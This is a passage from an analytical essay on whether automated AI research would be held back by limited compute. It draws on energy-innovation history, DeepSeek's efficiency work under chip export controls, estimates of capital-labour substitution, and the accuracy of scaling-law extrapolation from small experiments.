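Patent data show this delay in more detail. Popp (1999), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, collected American patents from 1970 to 1994 in 22 energy technologies, from solar power to the reuse of industrial waste heat, and dated each by its application. In most of the technologies, applications jumped during the energy crises of the 1970s. Their correlation with energy prices was strongest for current prices and fell quickly for earlier ones, so inventors evidently did not wait many years to respond.

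Patenting in most of these technologies peaked in the late 1970s, before energy prices peaked in 1981. Popp attributes this to diminishing returns, meaning that each invention makes the next one in the same field harder to find. The published version of the study, *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp, 2002), found that both energy prices and the quality of existing knowledge strongly affect energy-saving invention.

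An invention then has to spread. Popp (2003), in *Lessons From Patents*, describes adoption as usually following an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, speeding up and leveling off when few potential users remain. Some firms hear about a technology late, and others wait until it is cheap enough for them. AI laboratories might shorten this stage considerably, because they can copy a new method to all their automated researchers at once.

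Equipment causes a further delay. *Energy Efficiency and Directed Technical Change* (Casey 2017) compares a putty-clay model, in which research can lower energy needs only in the next generation of machines, with a Cobb-Douglas model, in which firms can replace energy immediately. Both predict that energy takes a constant share of spending in the long run. But to cut American energy use to 60 percent of its 2005 level by 2055, taxes would have to raise energy prices 273 percent above their untaxed level in the putty-clay model, compared with 136 percent in the Cobb-Douglas model. With identical taxes, the putty-clay economy uses 24 percent more energy over the next century. Two models can therefore make the same long-run prediction and still differ greatly for decades, and a software intelligence explosion would happen during the transition.

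### What saving energy cost, and how far it could go

Some of the progress in saving energy seems to have displaced other progress. In the 2012 data, when growth in the productivity of capital and labour was one percentage point slower, energy productivity tended to grow about 1.23 points faster. Hassler and colleagues interpret this as a fixed research effort moving from one goal to the other. Känzig and Williamson find only a weak correlation between the two kinds of progress in general, though they agree that energy price shocks slowed progress in capital and labour. A laboratory with a million new researchers would face less of a trade-off, provided that the trade-off comes from limited researcher time.

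The long-run evidence is weaker than the short-run evidence. Hassler and colleagues build a model in which directed research keeps energy's share of income constant in the long run, equivalent to a long-run elasticity of 1. The model's predictions changed considerably between versions. In the 2012 version, energy's eventual share was close to half of income if fossil fuel remained the only source of energy. In the 2019 version, *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2019), it was a little below 10 percent, or 100 percent if research could not be directed toward saving energy.

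The constant share depends on assuming that a given number of researchers can keep raising energy efficiency by the same percentage every year, however efficient energy use has already become. The early peak in patenting that Popp found is evidence against this assumption. The record since 1973 covers an improvement of only about 2.4 times, so it offers little guidance on whether researchers could make an input a hundred times more productive.

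### Chinese laboratories under export controls

The United States created a test of compute scarcity in October 2022, when it barred exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia, the leading designer of these chips, responded with the H800, a version for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. Stricter US rules barred the H800 as well in October 2023. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in 2023, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money.

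DeepSeek later published unusually detailed accounts of how it saved compute. According to its report on DeepSeek-V2 (May 2024), the model cost 42.5 percent less to train than the company's previous large model. It also needed 93.3 percent less memory to store the record of a conversation, which lets each chip serve more users. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) describes a model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, for any one piece of text. The company did much of the arithmetic with eight-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. The final run took 2.79 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Meta, which had far more chips, reported using 30.8 million hours on H100s to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, released five months earlier. V3 matched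 or beat that model on many tests.

One of the V3 methods looks like a direct response to the controls. DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 for moving data between chips, and scheduled calculations to continue during the transfers. A laboratory with faster links would have had less reason to do this. Scarcity is less clearly the cause of the other savings. By 2017, Google researchers with plenty of computing power had already applied one of them, activating only part of a model at a time, to large language models.

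The normal rate of progress is a more telling comparison. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that the cost of reaching a given capability was already falling about fourfold a year. By his reckoning, V3 was somewhat weaker than the best American models of the previous year, so DeepSeek had at best kept up with the trend, even if V3 cost eight times less than they did. Amodei runs a competitor and supports the controls, and he gave no exact cost for his own company's models. Even so, large savings at laboratories with abundant chips weaken the case that scarcity caused DeepSeek's. DeepSeek also did not exist before the controls, so there is no earlier record to compare its savings with, as there is for energy before 1973.

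It is also unclear how scarce compute was for DeepSeek. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including less capable versions made for China. The V3 run used about 4 percent as many chips. Liang's investment fund had also bought about 10,000 older chips before the export controls began.

Another explanation is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so that a company benefits from research done with someone else's compute. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, though it attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek.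 Distillation can help explain how a follower reaches a given capability cheaply, but it does not explain faster arithmetic or better use of slow links.

Later assessments suggest that efficiency did not make up for the shortage. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's best model trailed leading American ones, and that one American model achieved similar performance at 35 percent lower cost on average. That figure covers the cost of using a model, not developing one. DeepSeek gave more direct evidence in its December 2025 report on V3.2, which attributes the model's narrower world knowledge to less training compute and proposes using more compute to broaden it.

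The Chinese case is good evidence that scarcity changes what engineers work on, but weak evidence of how much compute research itself can save. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure covers only the final training run and, as the V3 report expressly states, excludes earlier research and experiments. The speed ceiling concerns the compute used for that earlier work. A laboratory could make training cheaper and still need as many chips as before for each new discovery.

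### Compute-saving research needs compute

The analogy with energy fails in one important respect, because the engineers who designed more efficient engines and furnaces used very little of the nation's fuel. In the model of Hassler and colleagues, the growth rate of energy efficiency depends only on the number of researchers working on it, raised to the power of 0.92. Taken literally, the model implies that a hundred times as many researchers would improve energy efficiency about 70 times as fast, however scarce fuel was.

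Researchers usually need chips to test ideas for saving compute. If this work follows the formula from the hundredfold example, a hundred times as many researchers would at first find compute-saving methods only about twice as fast. Each success would free chips for further tests, so the search could speed up later, except where it depends on near-frontier experiments.

DeepSeek had to test its eight-bit arithmetic in this way before relying on it for V3. The company trained a model of about 230 billion parameters on 0.9 trillion tokens (fragments of text), once with eight-bit arithmetic and once with more precise numbers. If that model activated about 21 billion parameters at a time, as V2 did, each run took around 3 percent as many calculations as V3's final training.

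## What measured elasticities show over short and long horizons

Economists have made thousands of estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, over horizons from a year to several decades. Davidson cites this literature to argue that substitution gets easier with time, and it mostly supports him. Long-run estimates are clearly higher than short-run ones, but the most careful of them are still below 1. Most would give a speed ceiling of 6 or less if applied to AI research with equal weights.

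### Factories facing different wages

The manufacturing elasticity of 0.7 that Epoch AI used in its forecast comes from *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2014), which described it as stable since 1970. The published version (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7 and a slight decline. In the calculation that lets every component vary by year, the elasticity falls from 0.72 in 1987 to 0.54 in 2007. That fall would lower the speed ceiling from about 6 to a little over 2.

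Oberfield and Raval compared American manufacturing plants in areas with different wages. If plants in high-wage areas use only slightly more capital per worker than similar plants elsewhere, capital is a poor substitute for labour. The elasticity for a typical plant was between 0.3 and 0.5. This is a long-run figure, because wage differences between areas last for many years and the plants have had time to adapt.

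Manufacturing as a whole substitutes more easily than a single plant does, because high wages also shift production toward plants that need little labour. For an industry, the two effects combine like this:

σ_industry = (1 − χ) · σ_plant + χ · ε

Here χ measures how much plants differ in their use of capital, and ε measures how readily production moves between plants when their costs change. With the average values for 1987, this gives 0.9 × 0.43 + 0.1 × 2.9 = 0.68. An AI laboratory would do something similar if it moved researchers and chips to a line of research that needs less compute. The gain would be larger than in manufacturing if lines of research differ more in their need for compute than plants do in their need for capital.

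Oberfield and Raval also followed individual plants over time. The elasticity was 0.21 in the short run and 0.34 in the long run, an increase of more than half. That increase would raise the ceiling only from 1.2 to 1.4.

### Lasting and temporary price changes

A company is unlikely to redesign its factories just because equipment is cheap for a year. Annual data mix brief price changes with lasting ones, so they can make substitution look harder than it eventually becomes. Chirinko and Mallick (2017), in *The Substitution Elasticity, Factor Shares, and the Low-Frequency Panel Model*, find that standard methods underestimate the long-run elasticity by 40 to 70 percent for this reason, though their preferred estimate is still only 0.40.

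An earlier version, *The Substitution Elasticity, Factor Shares, Long-Run Growth, and the Low-Frequency Panel Model* (Chirinko and Mallick, 2014), describes the method. Chirinko and Mallick took data on 35 American industries from 1960 to 2005 and applied a filter, a kind of moving average, that emphasizes cycles of eight years or longer. They then compared growth in capital per unit of output with growth in the relative price of capital. The elasticity was 0.41 for the long cycles, 0.23 in the unfiltered data and 0.19 for the shorter cycles alone.

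Using the longer horizon therefore more than doubles the elasticity but raises the ceiling only from 1.2 to 1.6. With equal weights, the ceiling equals 2 raised to the power σ/(1 − σ), which grows quickly only when σ is close to 1. The same increase of about 0.2 in σ, from 0.7 to 0.9, would raise the ceiling from 5 to 512.

If substitution kept improving for decades, the estimates should keep rising as the filter isolates slower movements, but they hardly changed when Chirinko and Mallick raised the cut-off beyond eight years. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each filtered value uses only seven years of data, too few to separate a ten-year movement from a thirty-year one very well.

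### Thousands of estimates combined

Results from any one study depend heavily on its data and methods, so economists also pool studies. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) combines 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and puts the long-run elasticity for the whole economy between 0.45 and 0.87. With an elasticity of 0.45, unlimited cognitive labour could not double the pace of research, but with 0.87 it could raise the pace about a hundredfold.

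Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies in many countries. The average elasticity was 0.9 when every study counted equally, but they argue that selective publication inflates it. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, so researchers who find one tend to change the method or leave the result out. They publish estimates that are too high by the same amount because those look plausible. By one method in the paper, positive estimates are six times as likely to be published as negative ones.

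Correcting for this selection lowers the average to 0.5. It falls to 0.3 if one also prefers comparisons between industries to comparisons between countries, and methods that use firms' response to the price of capital as well as to wages. The 95 percent confidence interval for this lower figure is about 0 to 0.6. Explicitly short-run estimates are about 0.4 lower, which puts the short-run value at roughly zero.

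| Source and data | Short-run σ | Speed ceiling | Long-run σ | Speed ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oberfield and Raval, individual plants | 0.21 | 1.2 | 0.34 | 1.4 |
| Oberfield and Raval, all US manufacturing | – | – | 0.5 to 0.7 | 2 to 5 |
| Chirinko and Mallick, 35 US industries | 0.19 | 1.2 | 0.41 | 1.6 |
| Knoblach and colleagues, US economy | – | – | 0.45 to 0.87 | 1.8 to about 100 |
| Gechert and colleagues, preferred methods | about 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 1.3 |

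Both pooled studies reject an elasticity of 1, the value at which the ceiling disappears. Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 implausible for AI research. A longer horizon alone does not raise these estimates far enough to support that view, so he needs a reason why AI research differs from factories.

### How the studies treat new techniques

One possible reason is that most of these studies try to remove the effect of new technology, while the reply to the bottleneck objection depends on new technology. The difficulty is visible in an equation that many of them use:

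log(K/L) = constant + σ · log(w/r) + (σ − 1) · log(A_K/A_L)

Here w is the wage, r is the price of capital, and A_K and A_L are the productivities of capital and labour. To measure σ, economists have to separate the effect of prices from the effect of productivity changes, which the last term captures. But if high wages prompt inventors to make labour more productive, the last term is part of the long-run response to prices.

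Suppose σ is 0.4 and wages double relative to the price of capital. With fixed technology, firms use 32 percent more capital per worker. If the high wages also lead inventors to raise labour productivity by 50 percent relative to capital productivity, firms use 68 percent more capital per worker, as though σ were 0.75. The ceiling is 1.6 when σ is 0.4 and 8 when σ is 0.75. If relative labour productivity also doubled, the full response would match a σ of 1 and there would be no ceiling.

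Chirinko and Mallick's estimate leaves out technical change common to all industries, because they include a separate term for each year that absorbs it. Oberfield and Raval compare plants at a single date, when an invention available to one is usually available to the rest. Their estimate therefore captures plants' choices among known techniques, but not the effect of techniques yet to be invented. In an extension of their model where scarcity directs invention, the long-run elasticity lies somewhere between their estimate and 1, a range compatible with either a ceiling as low as 2 or no ceiling.

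Leaving technical change in the data does not fix this. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that records of output, inputs and marginal products (what one more unit of each input adds) cannot identify the elasticity on their own. Researchers also need either price movements unrelated to technical change or an assumption about that change. In pooled studies, Knoblach and colleagues find that the assumption explains most of the variation between estimates, while Gechert and colleagues find that it has little systematic effect.

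Scarcity also doesn't explain all technical change. When σ is below 1, rising wages should increase labour's share of income. In Oberfield and Raval's model, inventions prompted by those wages can weaken this effect but not reverse it. But labour's share of American manufacturing income fell from about 73 percent in 1970 to 55 percent in 2011, even though labour became more expensive relative to capital. Much of the technical change behind that fall must have had causes other than scarcity, as much of the progress in saving energy did.

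Davidson's doubt about extrapolating from small changes in input ratios also applies here. Oberfield and Raval do not assume a CES function for manufacturing as a whole, and their elasticity describes the response to a small change in prices. The low ceilings in the table are therefore weak evidence against the reply, but the data also cannot show that substitution would improve enough to remove the ceiling.

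### Research compute and staff at four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity for AI research directly. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024, with one observation for each company in each year. They assume that a company always chooses the cheapest combination of staff and compute for the amount of research it wants. This gives the equation they estimate:

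ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/r)

K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the average wage and r is the rental price of compute. The constant can differ between companies. The estimate of σ was 2.58, which would mean that progress has no ceiling.

The second version replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford, which is proportional to research compute divided by the compute used for training, T. The equation becomes:

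ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) · ln T

This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean completely rigid proportions. Allowing for errors in the data, the 95 percent range extends to about 0.7, so a ceiling of 6 is still compatible with this version.

The two versions give different results because calculations became much cheaper relative to wages, while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Companies bought so many more calculations that compute took a growing share of their spending, which is how buyers behave when inputs are substitutes. Near-frontier experiments became more expensive because the largest models grew faster than chip prices fell. Companies kept paying for these experiments, which then took a growing share of spending, as one would expect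 if experiments and researchers are complements.

A major weakness is that Whitfill and Wu had no annual figures for research compute. They took a ratio from a press report, which said OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. The number of near-frontier experiments is therefore constant in their data, and they warn that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio has changed a lot.

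The assumption also puts the same numbers on both sides of the second equation, because K is always one-third of T. Research compute then cancels out, so the estimate depends only on how the number of employees changed with prices and with the size of training runs. This helps explain why the equation accounts for 98 percent of the variation in the data.

If the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, the constant would absorb the error and the estimated elasticity would not change. One commenter on the study calculated that its figures imply about $30 million of research compute for OpenAI, compared with reported spending of at least $1 billion in 2024. That gap affects the elasticity only if it changed over time along with prices. The ratio may be unstable, since GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's while OpenAI's development spending was rising.

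The low estimate for near-frontier experiments holds up better in other tests than the high estimate for raw compute. For raw compute, Whitfill and Wu get 1.49 (standard error 0.67) using only data from 2020 onward, and 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar to the original, but the original estimate was above 1 and 0.89 is below it, which implies a ceiling, although that ceiling would be above 300. The estimates for near-frontier experiments range from −0.77 to 0.13, and all of them are evidence of strong complementarity if the constant ratio is acceptable.

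The authors see a further problem with the raw-compute version. If it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to about zero. When discussing their results online, they said they would choose the near-frontier version if they had to pick one.

Commenters also questioned whether companies use the cheapest combination of inputs. One guessed that Anthropic would gain more from doubling its researchers than from doubling its chips, even though it spends more on chips. The authors accepted that the cost of hiring quickly could explain such a gap. If so, the companies had not finished adjusting to prices, and the data do not measure a long-run elasticity.

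The data also do not separate substitution from technical change. Between 2014 and 2024, researchers learned that larger models trained on more data kept improving, which gave companies a reason to use more compute per employee whatever the elasticity was. The estimate of 2.58 may therefore include the effect of new techniques, which factory studies try to exclude. But these techniques used compute that was becoming cheaper. Automated researchers would instead make cognitive labour cheap, and the data include no period in which laboratories had to learn to use much more of it with the same chips.

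Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomized trials to measure the elasticity. A trial that randomly assigned different amounts of compute to similar research teams would avoid most of the problems with prices and company accounts. But a trial lasting a few weeks would mostly measure the short-run elasticity, because the teams would have little time to develop new ways of working.

### Whether the history of AI fits low substitution

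Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that the history of AI is hard to reconcile with a low elasticity. His main point, in the same comments on Davidson's note where he made the abacus comparison, was that research compute has grown far faster than the workforce. If the two were strong complements, compute should now be so abundant relative to researchers that more of it would hardly help.

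With ρ at −0.4, the CES formula makes extreme predictions. Compute has grown about 100-million-fold since 2012, when the image-recognition system AlexNet began the deep learning era, and the workforce has grown about 3,000-fold. If compute and labour were equally important in 2012, one percent more compute would now speed up research by only 0.02 percent, and one percent more labour would speed it up by 0.98 percent. AI companies would hardly spend billions of dollars on experiments if that were true. If the two inputs are instead equally important today, the formula implies that additional researchers were almost useless in 2012, which Greenblatt also doubts.

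He draws a similar conclusion from the last few years. If the technique stays the same, the fastest pace that unlimited labour could achieve is proportional to the stock of compute. So if more researchers would have helped a great deal three or four years earlier, when laboratories had a hundredth of the compute, adding researchers now should be able to speed up research more than a hundredfold. An unchanged technique also implies that companies should spend a smaller share of their budgets on compute as it gets cheaper, but they are spending a larger share.

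The price of compute has fallen enormously, which would lead companies to buy more compute per researcher even if the elasticity were low, so the growth of compute is not decisive by itself. The raw-compute estimate of 2.58 accounts for prices and still supports Greenblatt, though the alternative estimate of 0.89 makes that support less secure. A sceptic could also say that better software tools have made each researcher more productive, so the effective supply of labour has grown much faster than the workforce.

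Davidson found the argument persuasive against the simple formula and became more confident that ρ is above −0.2 when the input is raw compute. He thinks the argument is less persuasive when the input is near-frontier experiments. He guesses that the number of these experiments companies can run has fallen slightly over the past decade, because training runs have grown faster than the compute available for experiments. Cognitive labour has grown perhaps a hundredfold, but only about tenfold after adjusting for duplicated work and the lower average quality of a larger workforce.

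With those figures and ρ = −0.4, if labour and experiments started out equally important, one percent more labour would still speed up research by 0.28 percent, and one percent more experiments by 0.72 percent. This fits with companies paying very high salaries while also wanting more chips. Their rising compute budgets fit too, since they would have to spend more and more just to keep the number of near-frontier experiments steady.

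Greenblatt answers with a thought experiment about a company that has OpenAI's chips, but whose employees think ten times more slowly and are at best as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. He expects this company to progress perhaps ten times more slowly than OpenAI. He argues that it would be a strange coincidence if faster and better researchers stopped helping at the level of OpenAI's present staff, so employees who were ten times faster and all as good as OpenAI's best might speed up progress tenfold or more.

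If compute and researchers were strong complements, the slow company would already have more compute than its staff could use, and extra chips would be almost worthless to it. Davidson finds this hard to believe, because the company could use spare compute to run automated searches over many model designs. He thinks the example is probably the best argument against low substitution between researchers and near-frontier experiments, though not a conclusive one.

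A speed ceiling could exist even if the CES formula is wrong. Greenblatt describes a model in which more compute always helps, but cognitive labour can speed up research only up to some limit. In that model, compute could grow for decades and remain useful, as it has, and a million automated researchers could still reach the limit. He thinks a limit as low as ten times the current pace is unlikely, but the history of AI doesn't rule it out.

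### When better software stretches the compute

A ceiling for a fixed stock of compute need not stop an intelligence explosion if software progress makes that stock go further. In the theory Whitfill and Wu use, better algorithms let a company run more automated researchers on the same chips, but do not make experiments cheaper. A commenter objected that they would do both. If the quality of algorithms, A, multiplies both inputs equally, the equation for their improvement becomes:

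rate of improvement = θ · A^φ · F(AK, AL)^λ = θ · A^(φ + λ) · F(K, L)^λ

Explosive growth then requires φ + λ > 1, whatever the elasticity. A low σ still limits how much a laboratory gains from labour alone, but other inputs now grow with labour. The authors accepted the point for raw compute. It would also mean that their estimate of 2.58 was wrong, because compute had become cheaper per unit of useful work than chip prices alone suggested.

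The objection assumes that software makes experiments more efficient as quickly as it does automated researchers. Another commenter questioned this because most experiments involve training models, while most cognitive labour involves running them. The gain in experiments also disappears if progress requires near-frontier experiments, since more efficient software does not increase their number. A laboratory could avoid this by holding the capability of its largest models constant for a while and training them with less and less compute as algorithms improve.

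## Running smaller experiments and extrapolating the results

A laboratory that is short of compute can test its ideas on small models. If a test is just as informative with a tenth of the compute, each unit of compute yields ten times as much progress, and the speed ceiling rises tenfold. But a company mostly wants to know what will improve its largest models, so its researchers have to predict how results from small models will change as models grow.

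### Scaling laws

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, so a lower loss is better. Loss falls in a regular way as developers use more compute for training, and a scaling law is a formula that describes the pattern. The usual one is

loss = E + M · C^(−β)

C is training compute, and researchers estimate the other numbers from training runs. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute the developer uses, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The rest is the reducible loss. If β is 0.15, using ten times as much compute cuts the reducible loss by 29 percent.

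A more detailed version, which DeepMind popularized in 2022 with its Chinchilla model, separates the number of parameters, N, from the number of training tokens, D:

loss = E + G/N^g + H/D^h

Compute is roughly proportional to N times D. If the developer splits compute optimally between model size and data, this formula reduces to the simpler one, with β = gh/(g + h).

To predict a large run, researchers train a ladder of small models, each with several times the compute of the one before, fit a curve to the results, and read off the predicted loss at the large run's compute. To compare two training methods, they build a ladder for each and see which curve is lower at the size they care about. They can also express the gap as a reduction in compute. With β = 0.15 and the same E, a method with a 3 percent lower M reaches any given loss with 18 percent less compute.

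A test at one size can mislead because the two methods' loss curves may cross at a larger size. Suppose a new method has 5 percent less reducible loss than the old one in a small test, but its exponent β is 0.01 lower. Its advantage disappears at about 170 times the test's compute.

Small errors in estimating the exponent β matter for the same reason. Over a 1,000-fold extrapolation, an error of 0.01 shifts the predicted reducible loss by a factor of 1,000^0.01, or about 7 percent. If β is about 0.15, that equals a 58 percent difference in compute, enough to hide a valuable improvement. The error grows with the logarithm of the extrapolation factor, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains, so each further factor of ten adds a little over 2 percent. Having to estimate E as well makes the forecast even less certain.

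### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Before training starts, developers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model's parameters change at each step. A poor learning rate can make a good method look bad. Searching for the best one on a frontier model would take many full-scale runs. Developers can instead search on a small model and use a rule to adjust the result for the larger one.

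The best-known rule is μP, short for maximal update parameterization. It scales the settings so that the model's internal signals, and the changes that training makes to them, stay about the same size as the model gets wider. According to *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026), the best learning rate then stays fairly consistent across widths, after accounting for the rule's rescaling of it for each part of the model. With Adam, a common training algorithm, a model four times as wide uses a quarter of the learning rate for most of its weights.

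Large runs differ from small ones in more than width. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that longer runs still needed a lower learning rate, and divided the rate by the cube root of the increase in length, so a run eight times as long uses half the rate. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, combined rules for width, depth, training length and batch size (the amount of data processed at each step). They tuned settings on a model with 50 million parameters and used them in a run with about 600 times the compute without further tuning.

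They also tried tuning the settings separately for 13 kinds of component. On the small model, the best shared settings needed 2.3 times as much training to match the separate ones. Separate settings also helped on the large model, but they sped up training only 1.32-fold, so extrapolating from the small model would have greatly overstated the improvement.

Many researchers have concluded that very small models are unreliable guides to large ones. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, attribute most of this unreliability to poor tuning. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked the predictions on models with up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not find a usable scaling law. With 64 combinations they found a law, but it extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate.

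Small models need this much tuning because fewer combinations of settings work well. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of the combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. The search still takes relatively little compute, since 256 runs of a 34-million-parameter model use a quarter as much as one run of a billion-parameter model. Someone has to set up and interpret all those runs, but that would be easy for a laboratory with plenty of cognitive labour.

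### What a fixed budget buys

Whitfill and Wu include the benefit of small tests in their count of near-frontier experiments:

number of experiments = x · (research compute / compute of a frontier run)

The value of x is 1 if researchers can learn only from full-scale tests, and 1,000 if tests at a thousandth of the scale are just as informative. Whitfill and Wu assume that a laboratory's research compute equals a third of one frontier run, which is too little for even one full-scale test but enough for 333 tests at a thousandth of the scale.

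Testing each idea at several sizes costs more but gives a curve to extrapolate. The table assumes one run at each size.

| Sizes tested, as a share of a frontier run | Ideas tested | Extrapolation from the largest test | Shift in predicted reducible loss if β is wrong by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| full scale | 0 | none | – |
| 1/1,000 only | 333 | 1,000-fold | no curve |
| 1/10,000, 1/1,000 and 1/100 | 30 | 100-fold | 5% |
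| 1/100,000, 1/10,000 and 1/1,000 | 300 | 1,000-fold | 7% |
| 1/1,000,000, 1/100,000 and 1/10,000 | 3,000 | 10,000-fold | 10% |

The largest test in each ladder takes 90 percent of the compute. In the ladder that covers 30 ideas, this test uses one percent of a frontier run, which makes it a near-frontier experiment. Most of the compute saving therefore comes from skipping such experiments and relying on a longer extrapolation. The number of ideas covered also depends on good rules for transferring settings between sizes. If every idea needed ten runs at each size to find suitable settings, the same budget would cover 3 ideas instead of 30.

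Whitfill and Wu point out that a constant x does not affect whether an intelligence explosion occurs, because it makes research more productive by the same factor before and after automated researchers arrive. The reply to the bottleneck objection works only if x rises as cognitive labour becomes abundant. If automated researchers could learn as much from tests a tenth the size of today's, the manufacturing ceiling of about 5.7 would rise to 57. AI companies already rely on small tests, so only improvements on current practice would count towards that tenfold reduction.

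### How accurate the predictions have been

Developers have been able to predict a large model's loss from much smaller training runs since at least 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a scaling law to models trained with at most a 10,000th of GPT-4's compute, and accurately predicted GPT-4's loss on a collection of the company's own code. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run started, without using any results from that run, but did not publish the size of the error.

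OpenAI also used models with at most a thousandth of the compute to predict how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were close for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

The best-documented recent case comes from Marin, a project that develops language models in the open. Marin's *About Delphi* describes how the team registered a forecast of the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model before training it. The forecast was accurate to within 0.2 percent. It was based on 81 smaller runs, the largest of which used 1/333 of the large run's compute, so all 81 together used less than a quarter of the large run's compute.

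An error of 0.2 percent is small enough to be useful for research. Nearly all scaling laws fitted without an irreducible loss have an exponent of about 0.05, according to the survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026). At that exponent, an error of 0.2 percent in the loss equals about 4 percent of the compute, while a method that needed 10 percent less compute would lower the loss by about 0.5 percent. Forecasts as accurate as Marin's could detect such a method, if they were equally accurate for methods that nobody had tried at scale.

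Marin later registered a forecast for a model of a different design, which activates 16 billion of its 129 billion parameters at a time. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports that the loss was lower than the forecast of 2.252. Scaling laws also work outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) used them to predict the losses of five particle-physics models, trained with up to 113 times as much compute as the largest run used to fit them, with a largest error of 0.66 percent.

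Forecast accuracy depends heavily on how researchers analyse the small runs. *Meta Models* (2026) compares forecasts for seven larger Delphi runs, including the one with 25 billion parameters. The Chinchilla formula, fitted to the 81 small runs, missed by an average of 0.149 nats (a unit of loss). Marin's own forecast missed by 0.018, and a general-purpose prediction model that corrected the formula's errors missed by 0.009. Better analysis therefore cut the error about sixteenfold without further training, a direct case of cognitive labour replacing compute. The best result is weaker evidence than a registered forecast would be, because the analysis was done after the runs had finished. Its error was also larger on the largest run, at 0.032.

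The Chinchilla formula falls short partly because it treats model size and data separately. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) found that extra data helps large models more than small ones. A newer formula from *Skaling* (2026) allows for this, and it gave better predictions for a 1.7-billion-parameter model left out of the fit. Automated researchers could presumably use records of old runs to look for more such formulas, but further improvements will gain little once prediction errors are close to the random variation between runs.

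Loss is easier to predict than performance on particular tasks. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, 2026) predicts benchmark accuracy for training budgets up to 6.7 times larger than those in the fit, compared with a 333-fold extrapolation for Delphi's loss. Small models often score no better than chance on hard tasks, even while the probability they give to the right answer is rising. Marin therefore extrapolates the probabilities and then converts them into scores.

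### Picking the better method

Small experiments can accurately forecast how an established recipe will perform at full scale and still lead researchers to choose the wrong one of two new recipes. *Predictable Scaling* (2026) sets out conditions under which small tests can replace full-scale ones. Repeated runs must give stable results, the gap between two methods at small scale must have a simple relationship to the gap at full scale, and the method that wins at small scale must be very likely to win at full scale.

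Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (*DataDecide*, 2025) tested how often results from small models lead to the right choice between sets of training data. They trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random starting points for each combination. They ranked the collections by the models' average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

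For about 80 percent of pairs of data collections, the one that produced the better model at 150 million parameters also did so at 1 billion. Guessing would get 50 percent right. Magnusson and colleagues used 100 tokens per parameter for every model, so compute rose with the square of model size, and the smaller models needed about 2 percent of the compute of the larger ones. The wrong choices probably do less harm than the 20 percent error rate implies, since random variation is most likely to reverse the order of collections that perform almost equally well.

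Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting curves to results from models of several sizes and extrapolating, but none led to better decisions than ranking models of a single size with the same compute. Changing the measurement helped much more. When they used the probability of the correct answer instead of the proportion of correct answers, they could predict more than 80 percent of the choices on several benchmarks, including HumanEval, with 0.01 percent of the compute. This did not work for mathematics benchmarks. The largest models in the study were much smaller than frontier models, so the 80 percent figure may not apply to choices about them.

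To test a change to the model itself, Lourie and colleagues revisited whether language models should have normalization layers, which keep signals at a suitable size, before or after each main processing step. Researchers originally took nearly three years to settle this question. Using models of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, Lourie and colleagues concluded that it is better to put the layers before each step, which is what most developers now do. Based on their ratios, all the runs together used about as much compute as five runs of a billion-parameter model.

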